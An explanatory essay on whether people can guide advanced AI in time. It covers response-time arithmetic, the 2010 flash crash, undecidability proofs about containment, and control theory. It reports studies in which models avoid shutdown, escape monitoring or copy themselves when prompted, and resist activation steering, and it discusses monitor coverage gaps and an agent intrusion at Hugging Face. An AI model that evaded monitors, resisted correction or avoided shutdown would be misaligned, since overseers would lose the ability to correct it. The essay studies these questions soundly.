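# Whether people can guide advanced AI or only explain its effects afterwards

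## What it means to guide a technology, and why speed decides the question

People guide a technology when they change what it does, or what follows from it, while the outcome is still open. Drivers do this by steering, and drug regulators do it through trials and recalls. It is less clear that people can keep guiding advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the most capable systems act fast, change from month to month and do things their makers did not foresee. If an effect runs its course before anyone has noticed and understood it, people have not guided it, though they can still explain what happened and perhaps do better next time.

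In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in an editorial in the journal *Science* that the period in which people can meaningfully understand and guide AI may be closing. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they point to AI systems that now design and refine other AI systems independently. They also say that AI systems can model human fear, uncertainty and the need to belong, and are getting better at understanding people while people understand AI less.

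Both developments bear on speed. If AI designs AI, new versions may arrive sooner, and engineers do less of the building work from which they used to learn how a system behaves. A system with a good model of its overseers may also be harder to judge from outside, since it can produce what they expect to see. The editorial is only a warning, though, and can't be used to estimate how long people have to guide AI or how quickly that time is running out. Such an estimate requires definitions and measurements of time.

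### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

The argument from speed is more than sixty years old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular opinion that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and used them to reweight its own strategy. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

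Wiener wrote that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine eventually, but not necessarily in less time than the machine needs to do its work. Human criticism of a machine may therefore remain "ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the situation to driving, where the car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has sensed the danger and reacted.

Wiener then distinguished two handicaps. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. The people in charge of a fast machine may be like the second patient, able to switch it off but unaware that they need to. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could halt it in a minute, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns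 six months late that he should have done so.

Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started had better be sure beforehand that its built-in purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also asked that human understanding develop in step with the machine's performance, which is harder. He argued that the same problem arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster, so slow processes can escape guidance too. His second example was the individual scientist within the history of science, for which fifty years are like a day in one person's life.

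Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program and lost to it, answered Norbert Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are ones the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

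Samuel and Wiener were largely addressing different questions. Samuel's claim concerns where a machine's goals come from, whereas Wiener was asking when people find out what those goals lead to. Even if Samuel is entirely right, the owner of the bottle factory still goes bankrupt, because the factory did exactly what he told it to do. Samuel's idea of "subsidiary intentions" even supplies most of what Wiener's argument requires, since a programmer who has not worked out which subsidiary intentions will follow has to take the time to discover them by watching the machine.

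Samuel did better on the historical record. In March 1981 he wrote several drafts of a review for the mathematician P. R. Masani. In one, he called Wiener's late views an almost paranoid obsession and judged the fears largely unjustified, since the computer had made a very large positive contribution (Samuel, 1981). But in another he admitted that computers had exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. He wrote that they were a million times faster than the brain, and guessed that all this would have made Wiener more afraid. Two decades without the disaster are evidence that people could keep up with the computers of 1981, but weaker evidence about systems that learn most of their behaviour from data, because nobody writes out the kind of rules that Samuel had in mind for these systems.

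### Control, oversight and monitoring

Laws and standards often require human oversight of AI without clearly defining it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize the European Union's AI Act, among others, for this and try to define it better. They start from research on company boards, where control means the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. They add that control happens before or during a system's operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or give somebody a reason to avoid the next one.

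Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses, as oversight. They also count an automatic alarm that calls a person when something unusual happens. Neither prevents harm by itself, because somebody has to act on the finding by using a control. They make this a general rule that oversight meant to prevent failures depends on control. This is the most useful point in the paper for the question of speed, because an overseer who sees a problem but has no control to use cannot stop it.

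A slightly looser set of meanings suits AI, where people often watch a system while it runs:

- **Control** is the power to determine or stop a system's actions directly.
- **Oversight** is watching and judging those actions, with or without the power to intervene.
- **Monitoring** is collecting and checking the records of a running system. For an AI model these may include its *chain of thought*, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts.
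- **Guidance** is any change that people make to what the system does, or to what follows from it, while the outcome can still be altered. It takes in control, but also laws, prices and product decisions that never touch the machine.

People hope to guide frontier models and agents. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each step.

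In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) ask what people lose when they "lose control". They find that most writers mean control of the AI, but they think the loss that matters is of the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Just as a farmer with a fine harvest stays hungry if he cannot cook, a society with perfectly obedient machines could fail to get what it wants.

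According to Chin and colleagues, anyone in control must be able to set goals and reset them later. Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system must not work against each other. Delay can break this control at several points. The indicators may lag, the people in charge may freeze over the decision, or the intervention may come at the wrong moment. Chin and colleagues count a lack of reaction time as a lack of capacity, just like a lack of force.

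Under this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far below superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) can cause that disruption. Control is also relative to a person and a level, so a trader may lose control of a position while the exchange keeps control of the market. Under so wide a definition, many ordinary disappointments become losses of control. Chin and colleagues accept this and say that such losses have existed for a long time, but it blurs what is new about AI. Their distinction between controlling the machine and getting the outcome is still sound, and it is the reason for defining guidance by outcomes as well as by actions.

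### Limits in advance or correction afterwards

People can guide a technology by setting limits beforehand or by watching for errors and correcting them. Engineers routinely set limits beforehand. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injector, which runs too fast for any person to supervise, so its designers build the permitted range into the device. People still consider fuel injectors to be under human control. People can therefore guide a technology that runs too fast for them to correct, provided they set its limits in advance.

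According to Manheim and Homewood, a preset limit is enough on its own only if the designers have a formal description of all the relevant systems and of every situation in which the limit has to apply. An injector meets that requirement, but an AI agent that can browse the web, write software and send messages is unlikely to, because its surroundings change and its range of actions has no clear boundary. In such cases, people usually add a human in the loop who approves each decision. Manheim and Homewood warn that this person may do little more than tick a box in a process that remains automated.

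Setting rules in advance therefore requires foresight, and correcting problems afterwards requires time. Governments can likewise act on the effects people expect (*anticipatory governance*) or on those they have observed (*reactive governance*). The choice is difficult because people do not yet know a technology's effects while it is young enough to change easily, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma.

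### The response-time condition

Before a correction takes hold, somebody has to notice the effect, understand it well enough to know what would help, decide, and act. The *response time* is the sum of these four, counted from the start of the effect. The *time available* starts at the same moment and ends when people can no longer prevent the harm or undo it. Correction works only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time available.

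The left side resembles the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American military strategist John Boyd, which many writers use to grade how autonomous a machine is. Manheim and Homewood point out that these writers neglect the "orient" step, which holds almost all of the complexity in Boyd's original. In the terms used above, "orient" is understanding. Much of the discussion of human control of AI is about who makes the decision and who controls the switch, but those may well be the quick steps.

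The left side is a sum, so shortening one term can save no more time than that term took. An alarm that goes off within a second helps little if the investigation that follows takes a month. Wiener's factory owner needed six months to notice the problem and a minute to act, so a faster off switch would not have helped him. An intrusion by AI agents, such as the one OpenAI's agents carried out at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, tests every term at once.

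People can also change how much time they need to respond and how much they have. If they set a rule in advance, they understand the problem and decide what to do before the effect begins, so afterwards they only have to detect the effect and act. Releasing a system to few users, or making its actions reversible, gives them more time.

Many harms have no sharp deadline and simply mount up. Then the question becomes what each month of delay costs, and the answer depends on whether the thing under supervision is growing. Suppose that it doubles every *D* months and that the response takes *L* months. When the correction lands, the thing has grown by a factor of

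2^(*L*/*D*).

If something doubles in size every four months, it will be 1.4 times its original size when people respond after two months, and eight times its original size if they take twelve. If it doubles every seven months, it will be 3.3 times its original size after twelve months.

| Response time *L* | Growth if *D* = 4 months | Growth if *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
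| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 10.8 |

Doubling the response time squares the growth factor, which is why the bottom row differs so much from the row above it. The formula also gives a deadline. If the harm becomes irreversible once the growing quantity reaches *K* times its starting size, the time available is *D* × log₂*K*, where *D* is the doubling time. For *K* = 8, that is twelve months when *D* is four months and twenty-one when it is seven. Tolerating ten times as much growth before that point adds only about thirteen months when *D* is four months. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, an institution must cut its response time by more than two fifths to keep the growth during that time the same.

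### METR's time horizon

The most quoted growth figure for AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests what models can do on their own. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, on that scale, at which the model succeeds about half the time. According to the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could, as of early 2026, do around half of the software tasks that take an engineer about five hours. The model itself may take far less time.

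METR's older estimate, based on data going back to 2019, was that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Recent growth has been faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses an enlarged set of METR's tasks, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a short summary on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 131 days, or a little over four months, when measured from 2023. The two columns of the table therefore roughly bracket the longer trend and the recent one.

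These numbers are uncertain. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which means growth by a factor of about 10 in a year. The newer estimate of 89 days means a factor of about 17. Between the two estimates, METR added tasks and changed its evaluation infrastructure. METR thinks the new tasks likely come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. An exponential forecast for a year ahead is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

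The instrument also has its own response time. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the strongest models succeeded at almost everything in even the enlarged task set, and that it would need longer tasks. On its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that limited capacity may lead it to publish a measurement some time after a model's release, or to skip a model altogether. The METR researcher had a similar problem with her forecasts for 2026. About a month after she made them, those for software engineering already felt much too conservative to her.

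Task length can grow without a matching growth in harm. The tasks come mostly from software work, and a success rate of one half is too low for many uses, including harmful ones. How much damage a model does depends on what its users give it access to, what they ask it to do and how well others defend themselves. Harm could stay near zero through several doublings and then jump when models cross some threshold, or it could lag far behind because few people deploy the new ability. The formula holds for any quantity that does double, such as the number of users of a faulty product or the copies of a malicious program. The time horizon supports the more modest claim that what overseers have to understand is changing quickly, and a test or rule designed around last year's models may fit this year's badly.

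### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Fifty years to the day after *Science* printed Wiener's article, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The case is useful because investigators could time each step, and because it involved both a preset rule and a human explanation, which operated on very different timescales.

Markets had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt. By 2:42 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down about 3.9 percent. Over the next five minutes, according to the SEC, the stock-market regulator, it fell another 573 points, bringing the day's loss to 9.16 percent. Part of the fall came through trading in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

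The exchange, CME, had a rule to interrupt chains of automatic selling. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell that take effect once the price falls to a certain level. In a thin market, each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another sale. The rule, called Stop Price Logic, depends only on prices. If stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, trading halts for five seconds. No orders execute during the halt, but traders can enter, change or cancel them.

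CME's executive chairman, Terrence Duffy, described the sequence to Congress five days after the crash (*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, 2010). In about half a second, several participants sold 1,100 contracts and drove the price down by 12.75 points. The rule halted trading at 2:45:28. The market reopened five seconds later at 1056.75 and climbed to 1097 in the next three minutes. No person could have noticed the cascade, understood it and stopped it in that half second.

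Duffy was praising his own exchange's product, but the regulators agreed with him on the main point. On a slide for a joint meeting later that month, SEC (2010) staff wrote that the rebound began with the CME pause. The final report, in the passage that Drum (2010) quotes, is more cautious. It says that selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest grew during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. Duffy's testimony also gives a reason for caution, since he describes several firms stepping in to buy at the very bottom. The pause helped, but nobody can know from a single event how far the price would have fallen without it.

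Understanding the crash took much longer. Staff of the SEC and of the futures regulator, the CFTC, issued preliminary findings on 18 May, twelve days later. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is dated 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Early explanations were also unreliable. Duffy told Congress that CME had found no trading in its markets that contributed to the fall in share prices, but the regulators later gave a large E-mini trade a central role in their explanation. According to FOW's summary of their report, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, one fund manager's automated program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51, as the market recovered. The pause had worked even though the exchange still had not recognised the cause days later.

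People can therefore sometimes guide a technology by acting on an event before they understand it. CME's engineers could do this because they already had the general knowledge that stop orders can cascade, a cascade would show up in the price within a fraction of a second, and a five-second trading halt on a false alarm would do little harm.

Other preset rules failed on the same afternoon. The market-wide circuit breakers, introduced after the 1987 crash, did not trigger because they required a 20 percent fall at that hour, and the Dow fell just under 10 percent. The stock exchanges had nothing like CME's pause, and Duffy reported that individual shares kept falling for minutes after the futures had begun to recover. He also blamed the differences between exchanges' rules for making matters worse, because when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading, orders moved to electronic venues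 with fewer buyers. An advisory committee to the regulators later concluded that the five-second pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members thought five seconds might be too short if a big news event were moving the market.

An AI developer who wanted such a rule would need a measurement that changes before the harm occurs, as the E-mini price did, and a way to halt the system everywhere it is running.

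## Whether control of a more capable system can be proved possible or impossible

The trading pause of 2010 worked because engineers had fixed a limit before the crash. A proof that a system would never do serious harm would be better still. If developers had one before they switched the system on, nobody would have to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. Several researchers claim to have proved that no such guarantee is possible. Their strongest argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve.

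### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program can show that it stops, but if it is still running after a year, it may stop the next day or never. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

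Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to a librarian's catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what he reads, so the entry is wrong whatever the librarian writes. Similarly, anyone with a perfect halting checker, which predicts whether any given program will stop or loop forever, could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

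Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If the answer to a yes-or-no question about behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer it correctly for all of them. Examples include whether a program ever prints the letter X and, if somebody can define harm precisely enough, whether it ever harms anybody.

### Why a perfect harm checker cannot exist

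Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as input and acts on the world according to the result. To contain it, people need a checker, *Harm(R, D)*, that returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" otherwise. A control routine then blocks or allows the run. The checker must always finish, always be right, and harm nobody while it runs.

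The proof that no such checker exists takes five steps:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation and cannot affect anyone.
2. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* and, once *T* has finished, does something that is certain to harm people.
3. If *T* stops, *HaltHarm* goes on to do the harm. If *T* runs forever, *HaltHarm* never gets that far. It therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops.
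4. Give *HaltHarm* to the harm checker. The answer "true" means that *T* stops, and "false" means that it never does.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, and even a superintelligent checker would not help. But it is about programs in general, whereas a developer wants to know about one. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a single machine by assuming that a superintelligence is versatile enough to run any program it receives as input, and that it can take at least one harmful action. A checker for this machine would then have to be right about every program the machine might ever run. Even so, the result depends on an unlimited range of inputs, and a real machine receives only a limited number.

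The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than the everyday one. A strategy counts only if it blocks the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed box that lets nothing out would keep everyone safe, but it wouldn't meet the definition because it would also block harmless actions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single checker that always finishes and is right about every program. Engineers can give up some of these properties and keep the ones they need.

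For instance, a checker can label a program "safe" only if it finds a proof, and reject everything else. For *HaltHarm*, it could reject any program that contains the harmful action, without determining whether the program ever reaches it. It would wrongly reject the versions in which *T* runs forever, but that would be no loss. Compilers already do this with ordinary software when they reject a program that might have run without trouble.

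Rejecting every program that can't be proved safe is a bigger drawback for AI. A trained model has no line of code labelled as harmful, and the same action, such as sending an email, may be harmless or harmful depending on the circumstances. With present methods of proof, a checker this cautious might well reject every model worth using. That is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which doesn't establish how many safe programs a cautious checker must reject.

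A time limit also makes the question answerable. If *T* may run for at most a million steps, running it for that long shows whether it stops within the limit. The check takes about as much computation as the run itself. If the machine acts on the world, the check also requires predicting how the world will respond, which no theorem about programs can do.

Engineers can also limit themselves to a class of programs that they know how to verify, as they do for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They argue that such a machine will be written in a fully general programming language, have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as its input, which seems unavoidable if it is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what makes a machine useful. They also concede that people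 run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a war. They doubt the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### Systems built so that people can check them

Melo and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. Since no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned (whether it does what its makers intended), they argue that developers should build only AIs they can prove are aligned. Developers would start with a finite set of components with proven properties and combine them only by operations that preserve those properties. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with its own proof.

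Their example is an ordinary neural network in which data passes once through a fixed series of layers. It always finishes, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and in principle a program could try them all and check every output. In practice a thousand bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, already allow some 10^301 inputs. (Developers therefore test models on samples, which gives them probabilities and not proofs.)

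So Melo and colleagues suggest filtering outputs with a *judge function*, which examines each one before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that no rejected output is released, but the value of that guarantee depends on how good the judge function is. They say writing one is the main practical difficulty.

The guarantee fails for agents because the judge function covers only single answers. A language model writes in a loop, one piece of text at a time, and developers already cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. An agent adds another loop, in which software keeps calling the model, perhaps without end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state it cannot leave, which amounts to a kill switch set in advance. Alternatively, developers could give the system a running cost, *C*(*t*), that rises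 with time until it exceeds any reward the system could still earn. The counter is safer because, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a trained model may pursue something other than the objective its developers specified, and it might then ignore the rising cost.

They also say that a system that always halts need not be aligned. People can at least decide whether such a system is aligned, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. An agent may do irreversible damage within its first hundred steps, so limiting its running time is a weak protection unless people also limit what it can do.

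### A gate that every action must pass

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works at the software company Mashin, starts by observing that an agent has one boundary set by what it can do and another set by what its rules cover, and that different teams usually draw them. Suppose an agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web, but a filter checks only the emails for confidential data. The agent can still leak the data through the browser.

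By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its actions will comply with a policy. McCann avoids this problem by applying the rules to the agent's requests instead of its program. In his design, the program can affect the world only by writing requests. A single gate receives every request, checks whether the program has the necessary permission, and carries the request out or denies it, much as an operating system does for ordinary programs. The gate only reads a finite request, so it never has to predict what the program will do.

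Full coverage matters because agents act often. If a monitor covers 99 percent of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99^*n*. McCann calculates 63 percent after 100 actions and 99.996 percent after 1,000. Real actions are not independent, and most actions that escape a monitor do no harm, so these are not probabilities of an accident. But someone who wanted to misuse the agent would look for the gap. The gate adds little delay. In 50 runs on McCann's own system, the median operation took 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it.

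McCann admits that the gate would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one, and that developers would have to rebuild most existing agent software to use it. More fundamentally, although the gate in the leak example would receive the browser's request, it would still need a rule for recognising confidential data inside a web address. If it had to judge whether a permitted message would do harm once somebody read it, the same hard question would arise again. The exchange's pause in 2010 was easier to design because its rule depended only on prices.

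In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove that full control of AI agents is impossible, again using the halting problem. But they think some "soft controllability" remains if many AIs with different goals keep one another in check. To support this, they staged ten ethical debates, in which open models changed their positions more often than proprietary ones under pressure from contrarian agents. These changes of position are poor evidence that having AIs with different goals would prevent harm.

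### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that no kind of control over a superintelligence is both safe and fully in human hands. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway |
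| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder of the road |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

Yampolskiy writes that "humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." He uses the example of a passenger in a self-driving car to compare four kinds of control. The passenger decides everything under explicit control, including things that may kill him, while under delegated control the car decides and he has to hope that its choices match what he considers good for him. The two kinds in between trade some safety for some control.

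He tries to prove that explicit control must fail by imagining the order "Disobey!" An AI can't obey this order without disobeying it, or disobey it without obeying it. This argument is weak because no person could carry out the order either, and a car whose only input is a brake pedal can't receive it. The example of the car on the highway is a better argument because it shows an ordinary order having a terrible result.

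Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard. He aims to show that people cannot have both control and safety with 100 percent certainty, and he allows that a compromise between them could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. His pessimism depends on the further premise that partial safety is worth nothing when humanity's survival is at stake. Someone who thinks cutting such a risk from ten percent to one percent is worth a great deal can accept his whole analysis of the car and reject his conclusion.

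Yampolskiy quotes his opponents at length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem for decades and expects it to be extremely hard, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design, so a single working design would refute it. Baumann puts the chance that advanced AI will follow its operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense, at about 80 percent. He argues partly that designers can choose a machine's structure and goals, which employers cannot do with staff. Yampolskiy rightly replies that these are opinions without proof, but he finds the same lack of rigour among earlier writers on his own side.

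There may also be an option between Yampolskiy's alternatives. In a forum thread, *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, one commenter imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to give people as much actual control as possible. It could manipulate them but would not want to, and it would carry out even a disastrous order after asking whether they were sure. The thread's starter objects that control means little if the machine could find a way to make people ask for anything. Another participant answers that an idea can make sense before anybody knows how to specify it. That seems right, but before building such a machine, somebody would still have to specify the difference between informing people and manipulating them, and Yampolskiy's worry about malicious orders would remain.

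### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, particularly the work of the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* is that a regulator can cancel out only as many different disturbances as it has different responses.

A dial has six positions in a circle, numbered 0 to 5. A disturbance can leave it at any of them, and an operator who can see the dial wants to return it to 0. If the operator can turn it any number of steps, they always succeed. Now suppose the operator can only leave the dial alone or turn it three steps.

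| Position after the disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result with all six moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best result with two moves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With two responses, at least three different results remain, however skilfully the responses are chosen. In general, if a given response leads to different results for different disturbances, *d* disturbances and *r* responses leave at least *d*/*r* results.

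Yampolskiy concludes that people will lack the variety of responses needed to regulate a superintelligence. He also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and argues that people cannot model something so much more capable than they are.

But the operator can also change the dial. If pins let it rest only at 0 and 3, two moves are enough. Only the variety that reaches the outcome matters, and people can often reduce it without understanding the machine any better. An agent that chooses among 50 actions at each of ten steps has about 10^17 possible courses of action. With three actions per step, it has 59,049. McCann's gate and a car's fuel injector both rely on this kind of restriction. It makes the system less useful, since many of the lost courses of action were good ones.

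Ashby also showed that a regulator can never be perfect if it learns of a disturbance only through the error it causes. Many regulators work this way, including a thermostat, which responds once the room gets cold. If such a regulator prevented all error, it would have no information to act on. People who learn about a system's faults only from the harm are in the same position, so they have to accept some harm or find an earlier signal.

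### Whether more capable models are harder to steer

None of these arguments predicts how today's models respond to instructions as they become more capable. Hoscilowicz (2026) tried to measure this in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* and set out three hypotheses. The first is that a system can be far more capable than people and remain highly steerable. The second, a rival to the first that he calls control collapse, is that methods which used to suppress bad behaviour stop working as capability and autonomy grow. The third is that whatever lets builders steer a model lets attackers steer it almost as well.

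He tested Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download and modify, in sizes of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each size came in a Base version with raw training only, an Instruct version trained to follow instructions, and a Thinking version trained to reason at length. The models answered 76 written scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or copying itself. He added to each scenario a short instruction encouraging or forbidding such behaviour. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

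| Model | Behaviour when encouraged | Behaviour when forbidden | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.6 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

One added instruction therefore made a very large difference, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Hoscilowicz also notes that the larger Instruct and Thinking models misbehaved less than the smaller ones when told not to, but this comparison rests on few misbehaving answers. The percentages for these versions are consistent with 71 scored answers, so the drop from 4.2 to 2.8 percent for the Instruct model would be a change from three answers to two. For the Thinking model, it would be from seven to three. Hoscilowicz advises readers not to treat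 differences of a few points as a clear shift.

The gap between the two conditions also shows no simple trend. From the small model to the large one, it shrank for Base and Thinking and grew only for Instruct, by eleven points. Almost ten of those points came from the encouraging instruction, so the larger Instruct model was mainly easier to lead into misbehavior. This fits his hypothesis about attackers better than it fits the hope that larger models will be safer. The larger models also refused more tasks when told to behave, and the Instruct version's refusals rose from about 6 to 20 percent, so part of their good behavior came from not doing the tasks.

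The study is evidence that control did not collapse between these two model sizes. The only intervention was an added sentence or two, and each model answered each scenario once. The study cannot settle the first hypothesis, because neither model is close to being more capable than people and it did not test a long-running agent with real tools.

Other work points to a similar result. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared prompts that favoured government power with prompts that favoured individual rights, and found broadly similar patterns across model sizes within three families. Researchers can also steer a model by altering its internal activity while it runs. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of concepts that could be steered rose from 5 of 23 in a model with 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 in one with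 6.9 billion, though it levelled off towards the top of that range. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a clear effect in all five of its models between 24 and 72 billion parameters, but its measurements in those models are too coarse and mixed to show a trend.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models sometimes resist internal steering meant to push them off their assigned task. In 3.8 percent of cases, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering was still on. The smaller models did so less often. This resistance helped the user, who had asked for the task, and McKenzie and colleagues were able to strengthen it through prompting and further training. But they warn that it might also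 work against developers who steer a model for safety, because the model cannot distinguish their intervention from an attacker's.

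## What can be predicted and tested before release

Developers have no proof of how a new model will behave, so they have to rely on forecasts and tests. Their forecasts are most accurate for averages and least accurate for rare or new behaviour.

### From training error to abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its training error measures how badly it does this on average. The error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Researchers call the pattern a *scaling law* and often write it as

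error = *E* + *A*/*C*^*b*,

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E*, *A* and *b* are constants. *E* is the error that no amount of computation would remove. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11 percent of the rest. A developer can fit the constants to several small models and estimate the error of a much larger one before paying to train it.

But users care about what a model can do, and average error is a poor guide to that. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that predictions from small models are used throughout AI development, for example to choose training data, but are not always reliable. On some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), only models trained with a great deal of computation score better than chance, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from small models' scores.

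In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" because they were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from scoring methods that make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a point only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get 0.1 percent of the answers right. At 80 percent per digit it will get 11 percent, and at 95 percent it will get 60 percent.

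Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a smoother measure can make an ability easier to forecast. But the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters, since a program that almost breaks into a computer does no damage. To predict that score from the smoother measure, a forecaster has to know how many steps the task has and how errors in them combine, which may be unknown for a new kind of task.

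### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

A small trial may cover thousands of requests, far fewer than the billions a popular model answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour at the larger scale from smaller tests. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has some probability of producing a given bad answer, even if one try is harmless. Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. They extrapolated this growth to forecast behaviour such as help with dangerous chemistry for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. A developer who tested a million requests could in principle forecast for a billion, provided that real users make the same sort of requests as the testers.

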